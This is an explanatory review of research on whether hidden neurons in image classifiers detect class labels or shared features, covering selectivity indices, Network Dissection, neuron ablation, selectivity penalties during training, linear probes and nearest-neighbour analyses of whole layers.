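# Do hidden neurons detect labels or features? Evidence from single neurons, whole layers and deep k-nearest-neighbour models

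## What does it mean to say that a neuron detects a label or a feature?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". The name of a class is its label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass a picture through a long chain of simple numerical steps and end with one number for each class. The designers assign each final number to a label in advance, but people disagree about what the numbers in between represent. Some seem to track a whole class, some track a property that many classes share, such as fur or a curved edge, and many track nothing with a ready name. One could understand a network by naming its parts after classes if these numbers generally tracked classes, but such names will mislead if the numbers mostly track shared properties.

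### Layers, neurons and representations

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in the list of numbers that the layer before it put out, and puts out a new list. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network f with l layers as a chain of functions applied to an input x:

f(x) = fₗ₋₁( … f₁(f₀(x)) … )

The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each neuron, or unit, in a layer computes one number of the layer's output, called the neuron's activation. All of a layer's activations for one input make up the layer's representation of that input. One can picture a representation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

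Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example of the arithmetic in *Neuron Interpretation*. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0.666. A last step replaces negative sums with zero, so this neuron outputs 0.666, while another in the same layer, with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, outputs zero. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, "neuron" mostly means a whole filter, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image to produce a map of activations. Some researchers call the filter a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position on the map.

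Training starts from random weights, compares the network's output with the correct label for many examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The label affects the weights only through this error, which is measured at the network's output. No step assigns a meaning to a hidden neuron, so researchers have to find out by experiment what hidden neurons respond to.

The output layer is different. It produces a score zⱼ for each class j, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

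pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

People often read the numbers from a classifier's output neurons as the network's confidence in each class. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 1,000 output neurons, one for each category in the ImageNet photograph collection. The two layers just before them are hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each.

Because a representation is a point, an input has nearest neighbours at each layer, which are the k training examples whose representations at that layer are closest to its own. The neighbours' labels can roughly indicate which class the input resembles at that layer. The deep k-nearest-neighbour model (DkNN) of Papernot and McDaniel uses the neighbours' labels in this way at every layer.

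### Label detectors and feature detectors

A label detector is a neuron that is active for nearly all inputs of one class and for few others. A neuron's strongest activations alone can't show that it meets this definition, because they leave out the class members it misses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a hidden AlexNet unit whose 60 strongest activations came from 59 pictures of Monarch butterflies and one of something else. The data held 1,241 Monarch pictures that the network classified correctly, so the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly than those 60, and 72 of them didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, a detector should respond to more members of the class than it misses at some activation threshold, and that most of the images it responds to at that threshold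 should belong to the class. They concede that where to draw the line is "a terminological point".

An older name for a label detector is "grandmother cell", after a conjectured brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) makes the idea measurable by counting a filter as a grandmother cell for a class if its activation alone separates that class from all others with high average precision.

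A feature detector is a neuron that is active when the input has a particular property, whatever the input's class. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors for edges and curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later layers.

Whether a neuron detects a label or a feature depends partly on the network's list of classes. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. In a network that sorts pets into cats and dogs, this neuron would come close to a label detector. But ImageNet has separate classes for breeds such as the flat-coated retriever, so "dog" is not a label and the neuron detects a feature that many classes share. ImageNet similarly splits buses into school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. In a network that classifies scenes, even a perfect lamp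 detector would be a feature detector, because the labels are scenes such as "bedroom" and "kitchen". The term "object detector", common in this literature, does not distinguish between labels and features.

### One neuron or a whole layer

Suppose a network has to sort pictures into four classes, and its last hidden layer has only two neurons. One is active when the object is furry. The other is active when the object is small for its kind, as a cat is among pets and a car is among road vehicles.

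| Class | "Furry" | "Small" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron is a label detector. "Furry" is active for every cat, but if the classes are equally common, half of its activations come from dogs. Trucks activate neither neuron. Yet the two neurons together always identify the class, because picking out one of four equally likely classes takes two bits of information and each neuron supplies one.

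The output layer can compute the score for "cat" as 2 × furry + 2 × small − 2, the score for "dog" as 2 × furry − 2 × small, and the scores for "car" and "truck" similarly, with the signs changed. A picture of a cat then scores 2 for cat, 0 for dog, 0 for car and −2 for truck, which the softmax turns into 77.6%, 10.5%, 10.5% and 1.4%. A nearest-neighbour search also gives "cat", because the picture maps to the point (1, 1), where every training example is a cat. Someone who saw only the neighbours might wrongly conclude that the layer contains a cat neuron.

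Saying that a neuron encodes the label is therefore a claim about one coordinate, while saying that a layer encodes the label is a claim about where whole points lie. Evidence for the second claim is not evidence for the first. The table shows what the 2014 paper on grandmother cells calls a distributed code, in which no single feature is discriminative but a group of features is. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the suggestion that a network's representations need not line up with its individual neurons goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981.

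The claim about layers has a weaker form, that a layer contains the label, and a stronger form, that it also sorts its inputs by label. If we add a third neuron to the example that records the picture's brightness from 0 to 100, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's representations) would still find the label in the first two neurons. But a cat at brightness 60 now lies at a distance of 1.4 from a truck of the same brightness and 5 from a cat at brightness 65. Its nearest neighbours will be pictures of about the same brightness from all four classes, so the layer meets the weaker claim but not the stronger one. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, call such a layer entangled, meaning that pairs from different classes lie about as close together as pairs from the same class.

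### Where the definitions blur

A feature may occur in only one class. If we remove the dogs from the training data, the "furry" neuron is active for all cats and nothing else. It then meets the definition of a label detector, although its weights have not changed. Only unusual inputs, such as a hairless cat or a fur coat, could show whether it responds to fur or to cats. Gale and colleagues similarly interpret their butterfly unit as responding to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories.

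A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The "small" neuron in the table also responds to cats and cars, so a list of the classes that activate each neuron would not distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the InceptionV1 neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle trait in common. They explain this by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably because it has more features to store than neurons.

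In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a neuron detects a label or a feature. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports "class-specific" neurons in an audio model that each serve two classes. Classical music and jazz share 26 of them, and angry and happy speech share 22. Switching off those 22 lowered accuracy for angry and happy speech and barely changed it for other emotions, whereas switching off random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. The neurons clearly matter to both classes, but switching them off does not show whether they respond to one shared property, such as an energetic voice, or to two separate ones.

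Polysemantic neurons have also changed what many researchers mean by "feature". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure in a layer's activation space that corresponds to a concept people can interpret and changes the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several competing uses of the word, including a single neuron, a direction in activation space and a component of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Contrasting features with labels requires the simpler sense of a feature as a property of the input, which a network can represent in one neuron or in a combination of many.

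### Two views of the hidden layers

Papernot and McDaniel argue that every layer's representation already belongs to a class. The last layer computes the class from the representation in the layer before, so that representation must have been characteristic of inputs from this class. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to the input itself. They conclude that when a network makes a mistake, some layer must have taken a representation that was "by definition in the correct class initially" and moved it closer to inputs from the wrong class.

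The argument shows only that each layer must pass on the information the next one needs for the network to give the right answer. In this sense, the pixels of a clear photograph of a cat belong to the class "cat". The stronger layer claim is that those pixels, or the edges that the first layer detects in them, resemble the pixels and edges of other cats more than those of dogs. This does not follow from the argument, and only measurement can establish it.

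The other view is that hidden layers build reusable parts and that labels appear only at the end. Olah and colleagues trace connections in InceptionV1 through which wheels and windows combine to form a car, and eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine to form a dog's head. Frosst and colleagues reach a similar view by studying whole layers. As they trained an image classifier, classes in the lower layers of its last block first separated and then became more entangled, while the final layer kept pulling them apart. They take this as a sign that the lower layers discover features that several classes share. But some hidden neurons look very much like labels, which is evidence against a strict version of this view. Feucht and Bau describe a 2009 experiment by Dumitru Erhan on handwritten digits, in which early neurons responded best to lines and curves, and late ones to entire digits.

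Papernot and McDaniel's paper contains both views. A few pages before the backward argument, it describes a network that typically first registers geometric shapes and colours, then combines them into parts of objects, and only at the end arrives at the prediction. The two passages are compatible if the hierarchy describes neurons and the argument describes layers, though it is still odd to expect a layer that registers shapes and colours to place a picture near others of its class. A year later Papernot also co-wrote the paper on entangled layers. In a blog post of the same year, *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst (2019) suggest that nearest-neighbour searches may work better when hidden layers pick up similarities unrelated to class.

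Researchers disagree more openly about whether single neurons mean anything. Olah and colleagues report that many treat the existence of meaningful neurons as almost trivial, while many others are deeply sceptical. Gale and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement comes from differences in the networks, tasks and measures used.

### What depends on the answer

Naming neurons depends most directly on the distinction between labels and features. Meta AI (2020) explains that class names are appealing because a neuron that activates only for cats is easy to understand as the "cat" part of the network. But such names can be unreliable. Gale and colleagues showed people images generated to activate one AlexNet unit, and the people saw dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

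The distinction also affects how to interpret explanations of single predictions. A DkNN can justify the answer "cat" by showing the training pictures whose hidden-layer representations are similar to the input's. If similarity in those layers depends on class, the labels of the pictures explain the answer. If it depends on shared features, the reader has to look at what the pictures have in common, and a dog may be among a cat's neighbours simply because both have fur.

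The same dog could also be a sign that the network is making a mistake. Papernot and McDaniel treat a change in the neighbours' labels between lower and higher layers as such a sign. Papernot and Frosst explain this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The early layers still place such an input near its true class, but the late layers place it near the wrong one. This works best if early layers sort inputs by class. If they detect only fur and edges, an ordinary cat will have dogs among its early neighbours, and disagreement between layers will be normal. The DkNN allows for this to some extent, because it learns from held-out examples how much disagreement to expect. It can tolerate mixed neighbours in the early layers unless ordinary inputs have so many that a faulty one no longer stands out.

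## What do single hidden neurons respond to, and does the network depend on the class-selective ones?

The most direct way to look for labels in a hidden layer is to show the network many labelled pictures and compare each neuron's responses to the different classes. Researchers have done this for thousands of neurons in image classifiers. Because a neuron can respond to cats without the network depending on it to recognise cats, some researchers have also removed neurons, or trained networks to increase or reduce their neurons' selectivity.

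### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience that several later studies took over. They average a neuron's activation over all the test pictures of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

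A neuron's class-selectivity index is 0 if its average activation is the same for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class. For a convolutional filter, the activation is first averaged over the whole feature map.

Suppose there are four classes and a neuron has an average activation of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, cars and trucks. Its selectivity is (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1. The "furry" neuron from the earlier example has an average activation of 1 for cats and dogs and 0 for cars and trucks. The three classes other than cats average 1/3, so its selectivity is (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5.

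The meaning of a given selectivity index value depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that is equally active for 100 breeds of dog and silent for everything else scores 0.82. It detects dogs, and "dog" is a feature in ImageNet, but its index is close to a label detector's. Because the index uses averages, it also doesn't show how many members of the class a neuron misses. A neuron that responds to one cat in twenty and to nothing else scores 1. A higher resting level also lowers the index. If the "furry" neuron put out 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, its selectivity would drop from 0.5 to 0.03, although the next layer could tell furry things from others just as well.

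Morcos and colleagues concede that the index is imperfect, because a neuron with a little information about every class scores low. They got similar results when they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information of any kind a neuron's activation carries about the class.

### Selectivity rises with depth

In two convolutional networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose from the early layers to the late ones. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, give more detail for VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. They used a different index, which starts from the N = 100 images that activate a neuron most and counts the number M of classes among them:

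class selectivity = (N − M) / (N − 1)

A neuron's class selectivity score is 1 if the 100 images that activate it most strongly all come from one class, and 0 if they come from 100 different classes. Rafegas and colleagues found no class selectivity in the shallow layers, apart from rare cases such as a "digital clock" neuron in the second layer. In the third layer, about 5% of the neurons were quite selective. In the fifth layer, more than half scored above 0.6, so each of these neurons had top images from fewer than about 40 classes. For one in five neurons in that layer, the top images came from fewer than 20 classes.

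Selectivity for colour, by contrast, fell with depth. About 40% of the neurons in the first layer and 30% in the second responded to a particular colour, compared with roughly 20% in the deeper layers. The network used this colour information, because its error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1% when Rafegas and colleagues gave it the same pictures in greyscale.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly give firmer evidence about early layers than about late ones. A neuron isn't a label detector if these images come from dozens of classes, but finding only one class among them doesn't prove that it is, as AlexNet's butterfly unit showed. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so a neuron's top 100 images cover at most about a twelfth of a class.

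Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, avoided this problem by measuring what share of each class's samples activate a neuron at all. They trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, on handwritten digits and small clothing images. In a digit network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, most neurons in the first two layers were active for some samples of several classes. This changed abruptly within a few layers, and deeper in the network each neuron was active for either virtually all the samples of a class or none of them.

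This pattern shows that deep neurons in these networks treat all members of a class alike. It does not make them label detectors, because a neuron that is active for every 3 and every 8 and for no other digit also fits the pattern perfectly, as does a neuron that detects the feature "furry".

Davel and colleagues attribute the pattern to how training changes the weights. When a neuron's output for an example is zero, no error passes back through it, so the example doesn't change its incoming weights. Each neuron therefore adjusts only to the examples that already activate it, and most to those that the network still gets wrong. Over time, its weights fit the examples that activate it better. This explanation applies to any network with neurons of this kind, but the sharp split may be partly due to the easy tasks. In VGG-M, with 1,000 classes, the fifth layer was still far from such a split,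 though two fully connected hidden layers follow it.

The index also applies to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses a variant for CLIP-ViT-B/16, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. The variant compares the highest class average with the average over all classes, including the preferred one. With four classes, a neuron active for only one would score 0.6 instead of 1, so the variant's values are not directly comparable with those of the original index when there are few classes. The paper also averages the variant over all neurons in the last block, so its result can't show whether selectivity changes with depth as it does in convolutional networks.

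### Naming neurons by visual concept

A high index shows that a neuron prefers some class, but not which property of the pictures activates it. One way to tell whether a neuron detects a feature rather than a label is to train the network without labels for that feature. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network to recognise scenes and found hidden neurons that responded to objects, although the training labels did not include objects. They showed people the 60 images that activated a neuron most, and counted it as an object detector if more than 75% of the images shared an object, such as a lamp.

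Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of filters. They assembled a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with almost 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each filter, the method finds the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the filter's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the region above that level, and compares it with the region labelled for each concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, both summed over the relevant images. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the highest-scoring concept.

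The threshold is low. If a filter's region and the region marked "bus" each covered 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels would be enough for the filter to count as a bus detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the automatic names for filters in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Among the filters that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the names in the first layer and 71% in the fifth.

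The names follow the hierarchy that the feature view predicts. Colours and textures dominate in AlexNet's first two layers, while more objects and parts appear in the fifth. Training on scenes produced more detectors for high-level concepts than training on ImageNet's object classes. If hidden neurons mostly copied the labels, we would expect more object detectors in the network trained to name objects.

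Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of neurons would look as meaningful as single neurons. They replaced the 256 filters of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures by rotating the space of activations. The mixtures support exactly the same classifications, because the next layer can undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned individual neurons with concepts, although classification didn't require this.

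### Detectors with many false alarms

A neuron can match a concept better than a random mixture does and still be a poor detector. Gale and colleagues applied several measures to the same AlexNet neurons and got conflicting results. Of the 2,239 neurons they examined in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of the 60 images that activated them most come from one class. They also measured the share of a class's images that activated a neuron more strongly than every image from other classes did. The highest share for any neuron in the network was 8%.

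Gale and colleagues also computed informedness, the share of a class's pictures that lie above a threshold minus the share of all other pictures that do. The best neuron reached 0.91, for Monarch butterflies. They report that over 99% of the pictures above its threshold showed something else, although their counts allow 98% at most. The share is still very high because Monarchs make up only about one in 580 of the pictures. An informedness of 0.91 means that crossing the threshold multiplies the odds of a Monarch by at least 11, but a factor of 11 only raises them to about 1 to 50. The neuron is far from a label detector, but it supplies strong evidence that the next layer can combine with evidence from other neurons.

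Gale and colleagues then looked at the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two versions of GoogLeNet and in another network, VGG-16. On average, pictures of buses activated these neurons more than other pictures did, but no neuron passed the 75% test on the 60 images that activated it most. The comparison is somewhat harsh because Network Dissection checks where in a picture a neuron is active, while Gale and colleagues checked the picture's label. A street scene labelled "traffic light" with a bus in the background would count as a success in Network Dissection but as a false alarm in Gale and colleagues' test.

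The type of question also affects how many neurons people find meaningful. In the study by Bau and colleagues, people could interpret 194 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer. Gale and colleagues showed people images generated to activate the fifth-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and asked whether the images shared a concrete object, animal or place. The instructions told viewers to answer "no" if they saw only a common colour, shape or texture. Fewer than 5% of the filters got a "yes" from at least 80% of viewers. A layer full of feature detectors would score much lower on this question than in Bau and colleagues' study.

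Perfect detectors do occur in other networks. Gale and colleagues point to small recurrent networks, built as models of human short-term memory, in which some hidden neurons responded more to every instance of one letter or word than to anything else. These neurons appeared when the network had to recall several words in a row, but not when it handled words one at a time, possibly because patterns made of shared features blur together when several items are active at once. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because it handles one picture at a time. However, the recurrent networks were also much smaller, so size could also explain the difference.

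### Removing neurons

All these measurements are correlations, so they don't show whether the network depends on a neuron. Researchers test this by fixing the neuron's output at zero for every picture and measuring how much the accuracy falls. Without "furry", the four-class network would label every cat a car and every dog a truck, and its accuracy would halve. But if training had produced three copies of "furry", each with a third of the original weight, removing one copy would not change any answers. A large drop therefore shows that the trained network needs the neuron, but a property can be important even if the drop is small, because other neurons may supply it too.

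Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing a highly selective filter did no more damage than removing an unselective one.

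Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales each neuron's activations, made filters less selective and networks more robust to having filters removed. They concluded that highly selective neurons may even harm a network, and that trying to understand networks by studying such neurons may be misleading.

They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that selectivity for features might behave differently. Some evidence supports this. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment by Ukita in which removing neurons that strongly preferred edges of one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak preference.

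Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They worked mainly with an AlexNet that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a fifth-layer filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel part of that. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in the layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

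The worst of 365 drops will look large partly by chance, since each class had only 200 test pictures. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random mixtures of filters, as in the rotation test, helps with this problem. Removing a mixture did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a single filter did. They also removed filters in groups, at each step choosing the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

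The two papers report consistent results. Zhou and colleagues also found that selective filters matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a filter was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most. Morcos and colleagues averaged accuracy over all classes, which hid this effect.

Although the network depends on selective filters, the classes damaged by removing them suggest that many are not label detectors. The network has no "bed" label, and its bed filter helps it recognise at least two kinds of scene that contain beds. The waterfall filter comes closer to detecting a label, but removing it also hurt recognition of "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a filter that responds to signs on a white background hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little else in common. Zhou and colleagues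 trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a filter, based on the filter's selectivity for each class. It was right for only 38% of the filters, though this was far above chance.

Results from smaller networks are similarly mixed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons matter for most classes, some for a few and some for none. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues found that the neurons most selective for a class are not necessarily the ones that class activates most. They conclude that neither a neuron's selectivity nor the effect of removing it is enough to establish its importance.

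Redundancy explains part of the confusion. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result when they removed single neurons, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several together. One would expect this if networks contain spare copies of their selective neurons.

### Training for and against selectivity

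Removal has another limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos point out. It disturbs a network that developed with the neuron in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. A network trained from the start without them might do just as well. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

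The loss includes the selectivity index, averaged within each hidden convolutional layer and then across layers, and weighted by α. When α is negative, selective neurons raise the loss, so training suppresses them, whereas a positive α encourages them. The output layer is excluded because its neurons have to be selective.

For ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, they obtained these results:

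| Training | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Penalty (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Stronger penalty (α = −3) | 0.12 | not distinguishable from ordinary training |
| Reward (α = 5) | above 0.35 | about 25% |

Accuracy fell below its ordinary level only when the penalty reduced mean selectivity to about 0.10 or lower. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity in ResNet18 lowered accuracy at every strength that Leavitt and Morcos tried. Most neurons still remained active for at least 80% of the pictures, so the reward had not simply silenced most neurons for most pictures.

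The four-class example suggests why rewarding class selectivity might do harm. It uses two neurons for shared features, and would need more if each neuron responded to a single class. A network pushed towards one class per neuron has less capacity to represent features that help with many classes. Leavitt and Morcos did not test this explanation.

A network could lower its selectivity index without losing selectivity, either by moving it from single neurons to combinations of them or by raising every neuron's resting level, as in the example of 11 and 10. Leavitt and Morcos compared penalised and ordinary networks using a method unaffected by either change, and the two still differed more than penalised networks differed among themselves. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combination of neurons with the highest selectivity, and this maximum fell as the penalty grew. The two changes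 therefore can't fully explain the lower index, though these tests don't show how much of the fall they account for. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same whatever the penalty, so class information close to the output apparently remained available in combinations of neurons even when single neurons lost it.

Accuracy on ordinary test pictures is also only one measure of selectivity's effects. In later work by Leavitt and Morcos, networks trained to be more selective were more robust to adversarial attacks, while those trained to be less selective were more robust to natural disturbances of the image.

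### Selective neurons early in training

If networks can do without class-selective neurons, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces them. To look for an explanation, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, over 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive modules during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last.

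They then removed neurons at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this did the most damage in the early epochs, while the trend in the second was less clear. In all three modules, removing neurons at random did more damage at every stage. Selective neurons in the early and middle layers therefore matter more at the start of training than later, but never more than the average neuron.

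Ranadive and colleagues got a clearer result when they penalised selectivity, using a very strong penalty (α = −20) on the first three modules. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but a network penalised only after five epochs did almost as well as an ordinary one. Further runs showed that a delay of a single epoch was enough. If they removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered, but this took more than 20 epochs. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs brought no improvement.

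Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective neurons begin as crude shortcuts. At the start of training, the early and late layers represent pictures in similar ways, so a rough class signal in an early layer can pass almost unchanged to the output. As the layers specialise, the network stops relying on this signal, and the selective neurons in the early layers are left over. This explanation fits the timing, but Ranadive and colleagues say it is still unknown how early selectivity helps training. A strong penalty in the first epoch may also disrupt training for reasons that have little to do with class information.

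In the last module, however, removing the most selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones at every stage of training. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in the late layers of their 50-layer network, but they removed filters one at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more of them. If several late neurons carry the same class information, removing one will do little damage, but removing most of them will do much more.

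## At what depth does a layer as a whole sort inputs by class?

Papernot and McDaniel's view requires inputs of the same class to lie close together at every depth, whether or not any single neuron detects a label. Researchers have tested whole layers in three main ways, and the depth at which they find inputs sorted by class depends a good deal on the method.

### Three ways to measure a layer

A linear probe is a new output layer that researchers fit to one hidden layer of a finished network. They keep the network's own weights fixed, collect the hidden layer's representation h for many labelled pictures, and adjust only W and b in

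p = softmax(Wh + b)

so that p gives the right class a high probability. The probe's accuracy on fresh pictures shows how well weighted sums of the layer's neurons separate the classes.

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new picture by a vote among the labels of its k nearest neighbours, and has no weights to fit. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a typical version for ImageNet, which stores all 1,281,167 training pictures and counts closer neighbours more heavily. The reported result is the best from four values of k between 10 and 200.

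The third measurement is the average share of a picture's neighbours that have its label. This is stricter than a vote. Suppose three of a cat picture's 30 neighbours are cats and the other 27 come from 27 different classes. The vote correctly gives "cat", but the share is only 10%.

A label can be identifiable from a picture's nearest neighbours but not with a linear probe. For example, the four-class network from the earlier example might have to sort cats and trucks into one group and dogs and cars into another. No weighted sum of "furry" and "small" could separate these groups, although every picture's nearest neighbours would belong to its own group. The reverse can also happen, as in the earlier example with brightness.

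All three methods can also find a label that the network never uses. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to a small digit classifier before training it. The classifier's weights were still random, yet the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through the layers. Most of the improvement came from the first step that replaces negative values with zero. Because the output layer was also random, it could not have used the labels. A successful probe therefore shows that someone can read the label from a layer, but not that the next layer uses it.

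### Probes improve gradually with depth

A network's layers gradually put information about the label into a form that a linear classifier can use, so later layers are easier to read even though no layer can add information about the label to what it receives. Alain and Bengio explain this with a picture of a lion and the same picture printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the picture.

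Alain and Bengio measured probe error in ResNet-50, an ImageNet network with 16 successive blocks. On validation pictures, the error was 99% at the input, 88% after the third block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, between the seventh and eighth blocks. They found this nearly steady decline surprising because training rewards separable classes only at the output.

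The comparison somewhat favours late layers, because their probes had more numbers to work with. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the whole picture, which left 256 numbers per picture in the first three blocks and 2,048 in the last three. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of channels can't explain the whole trend.

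This result is consistent with hidden neurons detecting either labels or features. A probe that reaches 24% accuracy halfway through a network with 1,000 classes does far better than chance, but the probe itself may be combining features into labels, for example "furry" and "small" into "cat".

The smooth average may also hide differences between classes. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) reports results from probes on the layers of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, with each probe recognising a single ImageNet class. Different classes were easiest to recognise at different layers, and for some classes the accuracy jumped up and down from one layer to the next. Some of this may be noise, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class.

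### Neighbourhoods change late and suddenly

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, took 300 pictures from each of 300 ImageNet classes and found each picture's 30 nearest neighbours in the 152-layer network ResNet152. The average share of neighbours with the same label as the picture rose from only 10% at layer 142 to 72% at the end of the network, about ten layers later. Other ResNet and VGG networks also showed a sharp rise near the end.

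Ten per cent is a small share, but chance would give only a third of one per cent, so the neighbours at layer 142 already carried some class information. Most pictures had hardly any neighbours of their own class, while a few had many.

Doimo and colleagues also searched each layer for dense clusters of pictures, without using the labels, and then checked which pictures the clusters contained:

| Layer | Main clusters |
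|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light and dark pictures |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 145 | Smaller groups, such as dogs, arachnids and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | More small groups, such as birds and ships, and some single classes, such as piggy banks |
| 152 | About one per class |

For about 45 layers, then, the network roughly sorted pictures, mainly by a feature that hundreds of classes share. The two clusters scored 0.22 against the division into animals and artifacts, on a scale where 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match. The broad groups were still partly visible in the last layer, where clusters of similar dog breeds lay close together and mammals lay apart from other animals.

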